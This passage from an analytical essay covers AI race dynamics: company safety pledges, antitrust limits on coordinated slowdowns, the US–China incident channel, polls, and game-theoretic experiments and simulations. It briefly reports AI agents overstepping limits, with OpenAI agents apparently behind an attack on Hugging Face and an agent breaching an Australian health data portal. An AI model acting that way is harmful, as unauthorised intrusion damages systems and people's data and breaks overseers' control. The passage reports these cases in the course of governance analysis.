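The embedded evaluators have had mixed results. In October, Anthropic agreed to an independent assessment by METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face attack. In November, METR reported that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. A rival or regulator would want to know this, and it isn't obviously flattering to a company that says it is being cautious. But Mowshowitz says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access of an employee, because both have trade secrets to protect. States also have secrets to protect from weapons inspectors.

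### The White House Accord

The companies' main joint commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six of them signed on 29 September. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes its four layers. Companies monitor their models during training and deployment, internal teams check that the monitoring works, outside auditors check both, and an independent committee of the board reviews the audits and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly and set safety standards.

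The Accord has no enforcement mechanism, and none of the four layers limits speed, so each company still gains as much by hurrying as before. The Accord might help if companies learned from auditors' reports that their rivals were being careful, but they would have to see those reports, or at least a summary.

Here are the main acts and proposals so far:

| Act or proposal | Cost to the company | Unilateral or conditional? | Reach |
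| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers at Davos, January | None | Conditional on every competitor | International |
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge, February | None, and it avoids a possible one | Unilateral | One company |
| OpenAI's pause, summer | Two weeks of some training | Unilateral | One company |
| Embedded evaluators, September | Some loss of secrecy | Unilateral, then matched by OpenAI | Two companies |
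| White House Accord, September | Audits | Joint and voluntary | Domestic |
| Anthropic's training delay, November | At least six weeks | Unilateral | One company |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, November | Small | Unilateral | One company |
| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Large, if enacted | Conditional on a law | Domestic |
| Coordination with China | None so far | Conditional on both governments | International |

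No company in the table has given up anything in exchange for restraint by a foreign rival. All the sacrifices companies made were unilateral, and their international efforts have so far been only words. We would expect roughly this from the first motive, but we would also expect it if companies were making small sacrifices for their reputations.

On the day Amodei published his second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Their proposal goes beyond anything in the Accord, but such limits would need a measure of intelligence that rival companies and governments all accepted.

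### Who gains from regulation

Critics say that established companies want regulation to protect themselves. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), applied a similar argument to AI in September, saying that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption from competition law are asking for barriers that would protect them from challengers (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to letting a few commercially aligned companies write the rules.

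The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that only rich, established companies could afford to comply. It reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, or $200 million a year, more than most start-ups could spend. It also questions METR's independence because its funders include Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. METR says it takes no money from AI companies.

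Anthropic's position in the market makes the suspicion reasonable. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Anthropic's shares rose 7 or 8 percent on the morning of the November essay, but index funds also had to buy the shares that day, so the rise doesn't prove that investors expected to profit from a slowdown.

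The details of Amodei's proposed law address some of this. He wants federal rules to be a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. A company trying to head off stricter rules would ask for the opposite. His waiting period would also hurt frontier companies most, because followers could use the time to catch up. Requirements for audits and embedded evaluators look more like barriers to entry, since they cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. Amodei aims his rules at frontier companies, so a newcomer would avoid most of the cost until it came close to the leaders and became a serious competitor.

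Offering Anthropic a different version of the law could test its motive. This version would keep the waiting period, exempt small developers, and have the government choose the auditors, who would be paid through a levy on the largest companies. A company that mainly wanted protection from competitors should resist these terms, while one that mainly feared a disaster should accept most of them, although it would have reason to object if the exemption covered dangerous systems.

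Even if the critics are right about the motive, the rule might still make AI safer. In most race models, fewer competitors means less danger, so a rule that kept newcomers out could both reduce the risk and enrich the remaining companies. The public would have to decide how much concentrated power to accept in exchange for safety. Karpf's objection to letting the industry police itself would still stand, and Amodei partly agrees with it, saying that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

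### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

American competition (antitrust) law makes it riskier for companies to agree on restraint than for each to show restraint alone. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, courts treat some agreements, including price fixing and bare limits on output, as illegal whatever the reason for them. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms.

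A pact among companies to slow AI development closely resembles an agreement to limit output. If a court treated it as only that, the companies' safety reasons probably wouldn't save it. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competitive bidding. The society had argued that low bids would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. Companies would face less legal risk if they did safety research together and each set its own development schedule, but then they would not be agreeing to slow down.

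Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* makes a similar distinction. In 2014, the FTC and the Justice Department said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. By the same reasoning, AI companies could probably share information about dangerous flaws in their models or reports of misuse. Discussing release dates, training budgets or the pace of progress is riskier, because companies compete on them.

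This distinction explains why companies seem to disagree about whether they need an exemption. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google needed no waiver to talk about safety. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

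The Justice Department has considered issuing new guidance, but guidance would only cover what the government itself will prosecute. Private plaintiffs and states could still sue, and an agency can't create an exemption that Congress hasn't passed. In September, plaintiffs sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies coordinated to slow AI development and that this could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

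A law that made every company wait would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying Congress rather than an agreement with one another. Without such a law, they could try the kind of restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's models, where each firm watches its rivals and slows down as long as they do. American courts generally require evidence of an agreement, and matching a rival's pace isn't enough by itself. But the companies would have to be careful about what they say. Amodei proposed a slowdown in public, and within 48 hours the heads of three rival companies had endorsed it, which a plaintiff could describe as an offer and an acceptance.

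## What governments and publics have said and done

Governments can agree with their rivals to slow down, which antitrust law makes risky for companies. The two governments that matter most, the United States and China, are still racing. Chatham House puts private AI investment in the United States at $110 billion, and says China's AI investment was set to grow by 48 percent in 2025, to $98 billion. Racing alone doesn't show that the two governments prefer a race to a pause.

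### What racing reveals

In a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or a deadlock, a country will race if its rival is racing. So once both are racing, an observer can't tell which of these games they are in. An observer also couldn't tell the Preemption world from the Trust world in Roussel and colleagues' model.

Suppose an analyst in Beijing initially thinks American payoffs are equally likely to fit a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt, deadlock or harmony. If the United States then races, the analyst can rule out harmony, and the probability of each of the other three rises from 25 to 33 percent. The analyst still cannot tell whether the United States would break a pause, keep it or refuse to sign.

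Other acts can be more informative. The table assumes that the government sees some danger in AI and that monitoring is affordable.

| Would a government do this? | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race while its rival races | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agree to an incident channel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accept a verified pause | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hold back when its rival does, with nobody checking | No | No | Yes |

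In a stag hunt, each country would slow down if the other did, even with no one checking, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would keep racing. Neither country has slowed down, so neither has had the chance to show how it would respond if the other did.

A government's statements are weaker evidence of its preferences than its actions. Like the chief executives at Davos, a government would praise restraint just as warmly if it meant to race regardless (a prisoner's dilemma) as if it would hold back when others did (a stag hunt). Signing a declaration is also weak evidence if it commits the government to nothing. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, China and France signed a non-binding declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain refused. Those decisions aren't evidence that China would accept limits or that the United States or Britain would reject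 every limit.

### What each government has accepted

| | Proposed, adopted or joined | Refused, opposed or weakened | Cost so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Dialogue and incident channel with China, human involvement in military decisions, voluntary model reviews at home | Global governance of AI | Small |
| China | The same dialogue and channel, a world AI cooperation organisation | American chip restrictions | Small |
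| European Union | AI Act, voluntary code for general-purpose models | Its own rules for the most general models | Compliance costs and €1 billion for enforcement |
| Britain | A government institute that tests AI | The Paris declaration, and its own plans for an AI law | £100 million over two years |

The European Union is the only one of the four with a broad, binding law on AI. But it has few frontier companies, so it gives up less of a lead by adopting strict rules than the United States would, and its law is weak evidence of how it would rank a pause if it were ahead. Chatham House reports that the Union has since moved from safety towards competitiveness, because of pressure from industry, fear of American retaliation and worries about growth. Other countries haven't copied its rules as European officials hoped they would, so the Union has less reason to restrain itself as an example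 to others.

Britain's government promised to regulate AI and then concentrated on attracting American investment. Its £100 million for the testing institute is less than the largest private laboratories spend in a week, according to Chatham House. Many poorer countries depend on the United States or China for AI technology and put access to chips and data ahead of rules. They may well want the leading countries to slow down, but they could lose that access by saying so.

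US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped move the administration away from a hands-off policy. Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* reports that he met the Federal Reserve chair and large banks' chief executives in April 2026 to discuss the dangers of Anthropic's Mythos model. He later helped shape an executive order that created a voluntary review of advanced models. The Commerce Department also imposed export controls on Mythos, and Anthropic had to negotiate with the administration to bring it and its consumer version, Fable, back online.

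The American government was willing to impose costs on one of its leading companies, but it restricted who could use the models, not how fast companies could build the next ones. Throughout, Bessent wanted to keep the lead over China. The order and the export controls show that the administration takes some dangers seriously, but not that it would accept a slower pace.

### The September agreement

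Late on Friday 25 September, after Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House published a fact sheet that included a US–China agreement on a super intelligence (SI) dialogue and an incident channel. The dialogue's purpose is "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The next exchange was due by November.

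In the fact sheet, "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI, not superintelligence in the usual sense. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use the new term. Reuters reported that China's statement of 26 September used a different name for the talks, the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, and said only that Beijing valued Washington's use of the term.

The fact sheet doesn't define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Before the summit, American officials had proposed a narrower alert system, for incidents that threaten national security. The agreement doesn't limit computing power or provide for inspections.

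Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, as saying that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States had also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI. In July 2025 China had proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation, so the two governments disagree about who should take part in talks as well as what to discuss.

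The day after the fact sheet came out, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). This is consistent with the agreement, because an incident channel doesn't slow either country's AI development. The remark leaves open whether he would slow down if China did too.

### How an incident channel could work

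VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, asked several analysts what the channel would need. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to tell each other about, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. An AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely reason to use it. Australia has reported a similar case, saying that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal.

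Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks. She said that if either affected the systems that control nuclear weapons, the message should quickly reach both leaders.

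A government that receives a warning has to decide whether to believe it, because an attacker could also claim that its attack was an accident. Suppose an American AI system disrupts a Chinese hospital, and China thinks there is a 70 percent chance that this was an accident. China also expects the United States to send a prompt and detailed warning after 80 percent of accidents but only 20 percent of attacks, since details would help China stop an attack. A warning would then raise China's estimate that the disruption was an accident to about 90 percent, and silence would lower it to about 37 percent.

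A channel can make an unreported accident more dangerous, because China now expects a warning. But a government can only report what it knows. According to OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack of 11–13 July, the company didn't find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. If the target had been a Chinese hospital, the American government might have had nothing to send for a week. The channel's safety therefore depends partly on rules that require companies to report accidents, and the September fact sheet didn't create any.

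Triolo also thinks the channel will last only if both sides can protect sensitive information. A detailed warning is more believable, but it may reveal how a company's agents work or how the company monitors them. This is a small version of the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe for weapons inspections.

### The November round

On 10 November, Bessent spoke to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a non-profit organisation in New York. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which summarises the prepared text released by the Treasury, he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, keep human judgement in command of the technology, and set up a direct channel for prompt warnings. Exchanging testing methods would be new, since the September fact sheet mentioned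 only an exchange of views.

He presented the dialogue as a way to avoid misunderstandings and told his audience to "harbor no illusions about the differences between the United States and China", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In June he had said that America's "biggest risk" in AI was China getting ahead. These positions are compatible if he thinks accidents can be made less likely without slowing anyone down.

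Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent announced one result on AI in an interview the next day. He described it both as a rule that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and as a rule that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". The first version would cover a drone choosing its route, but the second might not. The report mentions no definition of an incident and no schedule for exchanging testing methods.

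The Chinese account is broader and less definite. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) relies on Xinhua, the state news agency. It reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and make sure that AI always remains under human control. He didn't limit this to military uses, but the article presents it as something he called for, not something Trump had accepted. *Доналд Тръмп*, from the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, reports that Trump favoured wider cooperation on agriculture, energy and AI, and that the two presidents agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship.

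Neither version requires a country to give up speed or includes a way to check compliance. A human could satisfy Bessent's wording by approving every target an AI system suggests, one every few seconds. The rule could prevent some accidents if both armed forces follow it, but it is not evidence about a pause.

VOA's experts had expected little more. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the realistic goal was to start a conversation about how each country sees the risks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. He thinks China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. In most of the race models, a small gap also makes restraint harder.

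#### Chips

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on chip exports, with effect from the day the presidents met. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that companies headquartered outside the United States now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The aim was to stop Chinese companies from using American chips through data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

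The November rule removes much of the rented computing power that the United States could have offered China in return for restraint, without requiring anything in exchange. Trump did suggest one possible concession, telling Fox News that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced.

Bessent said Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200, the best chip they can buy under licence, because they were building their own supply, though he thought they were many years behind. If he is right about the orders, American chips are a weaker bargaining tool than they look, since China already seems willing to do without some of them.

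On 20 November, Trump said that the United States and China could work together on safeguards, and also that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Cui Fan, a Chinese professor of trade, concluded that Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

### A ranking that fits the record

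Gan's formula can produce the ranking that Cui describes. One example starts from the earlier case, in which the leader expects 0.8 of the strategic control in a race, while a pause would let the follower catch up. It uses the same invented incident channel, which cuts the risk of a race by five percentage points, and sets the burden of monitoring a pause at 0.86, as in the equal-share example.

| Regime | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
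| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident channel | 1.93 | 0.37 |
| No agreement | 1.72 | 0.28 |
| Verified pause | 1.64 | 1.64 |

This leader would agree to the channel but refuse the pause, as the United States has done so far. Yet it accepts all of Gan's risk estimates, including a 40 percent chance of disaster if both countries race. So Trump's refusal to slow AI development doesn't prove that his administration thinks the danger is small. Cheaper monitoring, or a pause that preserved more of the lead, could change how this leader ranks the options.

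The follower's column fits the record less well. A follower with these payoffs would ask for a pause, but Xi asked only for coordination and human control. China may expect to do better in a race than this example assumes, see less danger, or fear inspectors. It may also expect any freeze to preserve the American lead. Global Times makes that argument about nuclear weapons, calling talks with the United States and Russia on three-way limits unfair and unrealistic because China's arsenal is so much smaller. The same argument would apply to a cap that left the United States with most of the world's computing power.

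Chatham House explains the American position differently, saying that the United States has no incentive to limit its AI industry through international agreements when it can regulate at home if it chooses. That is true of dangers that come only from American companies, but American law can't prevent an accident in China. An agreement is useful to Washington to the extent that Washington also fears Chinese systems, and Bessent says it does.

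### What polls measure

The American public seems more willing than its government to wait. Roussel and colleagues cite polling by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. In that polling, 64 percent of Americans said superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Roussel and colleagues say a Reuters/Ipsos poll supports this finding. In 2023, about 60 percent of Americans backed the institute's call for a six-month pause, and 43 percent told the pollster YouGov they were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing human extinction.

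If those two groups of respondents in 2023 were comparable, at least 17 percent of the public supported a pause without being even somewhat concerned about extinction. They may have been thinking of jobs, fraud or something else. Support for a pause therefore can't be used to measure belief in the most extreme danger, which is what makes losing control worse in Roussel and colleagues' model.

They use the polls as part of their evidence that people see a growing danger. The figures of about 60 and 64 percent are too weak to support that because they come from different questions. One was about a six-month pause, and the other was about waiting for proof of safety, however long it takes.

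A question about whether anyone should build superintelligence also doesn't measure what people want their own country to do if a rival goes ahead. Someone who wants the whole world to wait might still want the United States to race against China. Pollsters could test this by telling a random half of respondents that inspectors have confirmed a Chinese pause, telling the other half that China is still racing, and asking both whether the United States should pause.

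| Would support an American pause | If China has paused | If China is racing | What most people's answers resemble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hypothetical result A | 70% | 30% | Stag hunt |
| Hypothetical result B | 40% | 30% | Prisoner's dilemma or deadlock |
| Hypothetical result C | 70% | 65% | Harmony |

All three results are compatible with 64 percent wanting proof of safety first. A second question, asking whether respondents prefer a joint pause to a joint race, would distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from deadlock. The survey could also vary the treaty's terms, such as its length, the chance that inspectors catch a cheat, and whether foreign inspectors may enter American laboratories. Running it in China would be at least as useful, and running it among the officials who would negotiate the treaty would be even more useful.

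### Two tables at once

Even an accurate poll wouldn't predict policy, because the public doesn't negotiate. Political scientist Robert Putnam's 1988 article *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* describes a national leader as playing two games at once, one with foreign governments and one with the people at home whose consent the leader needs. Putnam called the set of agreements those people would accept the win-set. Two countries can reach a lasting deal only if their win-sets overlap.

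In the example with control shares of 0.6 and 0.4, a joint pause gives the two countries together 3.0 more than a race would, before monitoring is taken into account. If each country's domestic critics insist on a minimum gain, a deal is possible as long as the two minimums add up to no more than 3.0. If the Senate insists on 2.0 and the Chinese leadership on 0.5, and the negotiators split the remaining 0.5 equally, the United States gets 2.25 and China 0.75. Without these demands, each would get 1.5.

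A demanding Senate can therefore help an American negotiator, who can truthfully say that it would never pass a weaker deal. But if the Senate insists on 2.6, the minimums add up to 3.1 and there is no deal. Monitoring leaves far less room for such demands, because it takes 1.28 from each side at the start of the pause. That reduces the combined gain to 0.44, or to 0.82 with the best-designed payment to the follower.

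The American win-set, meaning the range of treaties the Senate would ratify, looks small. Two-thirds of the senators voting must approve a treaty, so 34 can block it. *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), an article on Senator Jim Banks' website, names him among the politicians worried about losing America's lead. Its title quotes Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. A legislator who describes China as a supervillain will find it hard to vote for a pause that lets China catch up.

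Trump avoided this problem in September and November because neither a dialogue nor a channel needs a Senate vote, but a later president can drop both as easily as Trump set them up. Xi doesn't need a legislature's free vote, but he does need the armed forces and the companies to carry out what he signs. Outsiders can see much less of that bargaining, so a Chinese negotiator who claims that opponents at home won't accept a term is harder to believe.

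A government may also break a deal that its leader meant to keep, because the legislature refuses to approve it. Putnam called this involuntary defection, and it makes a government's conduct even harder to interpret. If the Senate rejected a pause, Beijing would see the United States keep racing and couldn't be sure whether the president had ever intended to stop.

Both sides of the argument can appear within one administration. Bessent leads the talks with China but was also frustrated that the Commerce Department had taken so long to restrict some of Nvidia's exports, according to Head Topics. Trump had put off tougher limits, saying one shouldn't insult China just before a visit. The rule is meant to constrain a foreign industry, and its exemption for companies with American headquarters looks like a concession to American industry.

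Voters affect the win-set mainly through what they reward. The Republicans lost ground in the midterm elections in November. George Chen, a consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, said a farm deal with China could help Trump in agricultural states and would be easier to reach than one on AI or chips. Farmers know what they gain from selling soybeans, but the benefits of a safer AI race are spread over everyone, and the companies that would lose sales are few and well organised. The 64 percent majority may therefore have less influence than a few firms, which agreed only to a voluntary accord in September.

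Foreign talks can also strengthen one side of a domestic argument. Putnam's main example was the Bonn summit of 1978, where West Germany promised to stimulate its economy and the United States promised to let oil prices rise. In each government, people who already wanted the policy used the foreign demand to get it through. The incident channel could have a similar effect, because a government that has promised China prompt warnings needs a law requiring its own companies to report incidents.

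Chatham House thinks lasting rules may come only after a crisis makes inaction too harmful. A disaster that people in both the United States and China blamed on AI would widen the range of agreements each government could get approved at home. If either public blamed the other country instead, it would be more afraid of AI but less willing to trust that country to keep an agreement.

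## Experiments, simulations and exercises with players

Researchers can create a situation that the United States and China have not yet faced, in which one racer sees the other hold back. They have paid people to play a race, simulated players who copy one another, asked language models to make the players' choices, and had teams act out a crisis.

### A race for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired strangers online and asked each to run a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more in that round, 2.4 units rather than 1 against a Safe opponent and 2 rather than 0.6 against an Unsafe one. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent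 chance of ending after each round. The company in front at the end won 100 units, or each company got 50 if they tied.

Only a winner could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a fixed maximum (10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. For example, a winner in the 60 percent group that had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30 percent risk.

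Of 471 recruits, 340 finished. They received £2 for taking part and a bonus of up to £5. The prize of 100 units was worth £2.

The paper's formulas show which game each group was playing, if each player makes the same choice in every round:

| Maximum risk | Unsafe alone | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Safe alone | Game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
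| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |

In the 60 percent group, a player should choose Safe only if they are at least 68 percent sure that their opponent will too. In the 90 percent group, they need to be only 3 percent sure. If players had followed these payoffs, the 90 percent group would have chosen Safe far more often.

From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time in the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time in both the 60 and 90 percent groups. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had registered their main prediction that people would choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60. The difference was 0.03 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. They had also predicted that people's attitudes to risk, which they tested with a separate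 choice of gambles, would affect how often they chose Unsafe, but they found no such link.

The researchers added the 10 percent group later, after the first results surprised them. Its higher rate of Unsafe choices is hard to interpret because 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. The difference in Unsafe choices is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for nationality, other personal characteristics and partners' influence on each other.

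One reason for the weak response to risk may be that choosing Unsafe even once can raise a player's expected payoff so much in this game. In a nine-round race against an opponent that always chooses Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe once wins by half a step. Even at the highest maximum risk, the player's risk of a setback is only 10 percent, and the expected payoff is about 99 instead of 59. An AI race in which a tiny lead was worth much less would not create this incentive.

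#### Copying the rival and falling behind

The paper's other findings come from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han chose after seeing the data, so they are hypotheses that still need testing. The clearest is that people tend to match their opponents, roughly as Fudenberg and Koh's firms do when they slow down only as long as their rivals do. Among participants who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe. But the figure is only about 1.3, just short of statistical significance, in the preregistered analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout.

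The evidence for the title's claim, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker. The paper fits four statistical models that include a player's position in the race, and being behind significantly raises Unsafe choices in only one of them. That result applies to rounds after both players had chosen Safe, when being one step further behind would raise a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57 percent. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the model instead estimates that those ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. Players also reached their positions through their own earlier choices, so cautious and reckless people ended up in different positions. Giving a randomly chosen player in each pair a head start would be a better test.

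#### A private risk

In the experiment, unlike in most race models, a disaster harms only the winner, so losing is safe. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, and in Gan's, a disaster harms everyone, so coming second offers no protection. If the maximum risk in the experiment is 90 percent and the opponent always chooses Unsafe, a player can do well by choosing Safe once and Unsafe from then on. The player stays half a step behind, never faces the risk, and earns 16.6 in a nine-round race, compared with 6.8 for a player who ties by always choosing Unsafe.

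The experiment is evidence about how people respond to a rival's choices when each player risks only a small sum of their own, but it doesn't show whether fear of a shared catastrophe would hold them back. A version in which one player's setback wiped out both players' earnings would come closer to testing that, although losing £2 is far less serious than a threat to a country's survival.

### Strategies that spread by imitation

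The models in earlier sections assume that each side works out its best move. Evolutionary game theory assumes instead that players copy whoever is doing well. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, apply it to AI with a simulated population of 100 developers. Each has a fixed strategy, such as always taking precautions, never taking them, or starting safely and then copying the opponent's last move. Developers race in pairs. From time to time one compares its payoff with another's and may adopt the other's strategy, with probability

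1/(1 + e^(−β × payoff difference)),

where the payoff difference is how much more the other developer earns, and β measures how strongly success attracts imitators.

A race consists of a number of development steps. Each step brings in a small profit, and the developer that finishes first wins a large prize. Taking precautions costs money, and skipping them makes a developer s times as fast. A developer that always skips them loses everything with probability p.

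If the race is short, the prize matters far more than the profits along the way. The prize is worth 1, and payoffs are per unit of time, so faster developers collect prizes more often. Two safe developers get ½ each, and two unsafe ones get (1 − p)s/2 each. If a safe developer races an unsafe one, the unsafe one gets (1 − p)s and the safe one gets nothing.

Developers are therefore better off if all of them are safe than if all are unsafe when p is above 1 − 1/s. But safety spreads only if it also does better against an even mixture of safe and unsafe rivals. This requires ½ to be greater than (1 − p)s + (1 − p)s/2, which means p must be above 1 − 1/(3s). When p is between the two thresholds, developers would be better off if everyone were safe, but they imitate unsafe developers instead.

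| Speed gained by skipping precautions | A safety rule makes developers worse off | A safety rule makes them better off | Safety spreads without a rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.25 times as fast | Risk below 20% | 20% to 73% | Above 73% |
| 1.5 times | Below 33% | 33% to 78% | Above 78% |
| Twice | Below 50% | 50% to 83% | Above 83% |

With more than two developers in each race, the middle range widens and the last column disappears, because one unsafe developer can beat all the safe ones.

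In a very long race, the profits from each step matter more than the prize, and developers can be too cautious. With Han and colleagues' usual parameter values, safe development spreads at any level of risk if monitors catch half of all unsafe steps and developers earn nothing from the steps caught. When the risk is below a third, however, developers would earn more if everyone skipped precautions. The paper recommends encouraging risk-taking in such cases.

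That advice is based only on what developers earn. If outsiders also lose as much as the prize is worth in each disaster, the risk above which a safety rule is worthwhile falls from 33 to about 17 percent in a short race with s at 1.5. If they lose nine times the value of the prize, it falls to about 3 percent. A regulator who used the original thresholds would permit a great deal of danger to the public.

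Imitation reasonably describes how testing practices might spread among many companies that release many products. It fits a single decisive race between two superpowers much less well, because they have no earlier races whose winners they could copy, and nobody could learn from a disaster that killed everyone. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that existing models mostly assume an arms race or a winner-takes-all contest and neglect the social setting. Companies might instead set up shared safety tests or agree to spread extraordinary profits widely.

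#### Unequal players

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) puts the same developers on a network, where each competes only with its neighbours. The results hardly change when every developer has four neighbours, but unsafe development becomes much rarer in short races when a few developers have very many connections and most have few. In long races, one highly connected developer committed to safety is usually enough to make everyone in a population of about a thousand develop safely.

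This works because a well-connected developer takes part in more races, so its total payoff is higher and its neighbours copy it. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each developer's payoff by its number of connections, most of the benefit disappears. The developers also differ in connections, not in capability, so the result has little bearing on a race between a leader and a follower. It might apply to a large cloud company that competes in dozens of markets and whose safety practices smaller firms imitate.

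#### Fitting the model to people

Fernández Domingos and Han interpreted their own experiment with an evolutionary model, to which they added a fourth strategy that starts with Unsafe and then copies the opponent. When success strongly attracts imitators (β = 2), never taking precautions prevails at a maximum risk of 10 percent, the new strategy at 60 percent, and starting safely and then copying at 90 percent. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives this model's predicted rates of Unsafe choices at those three risk levels as 99, 98 and 2 percent. The participants' actual rates were 64, 56 and 56 percent.

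The model matches people's behavior better when β is only 0.01. A developer whose rival earned 50 units more would then copy that rival with a probability of 62 percent, instead of almost certainly. The researchers chose this β to fit three results they already had, so the match doesn't test the model. It does suggest that participants responded to payoffs much more weakly than the standard theory assumes.

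### Language models as players

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 1,535 short stories about dangerous choices. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. GPT-5.1, one of the models tested, wrote the stories to match standard games and then checked them. Each model played against itself, making one choice for each side. The table shows how often the models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff, as an average across all 15 and individually for four of them.

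| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 47% | 57% | 77% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% |

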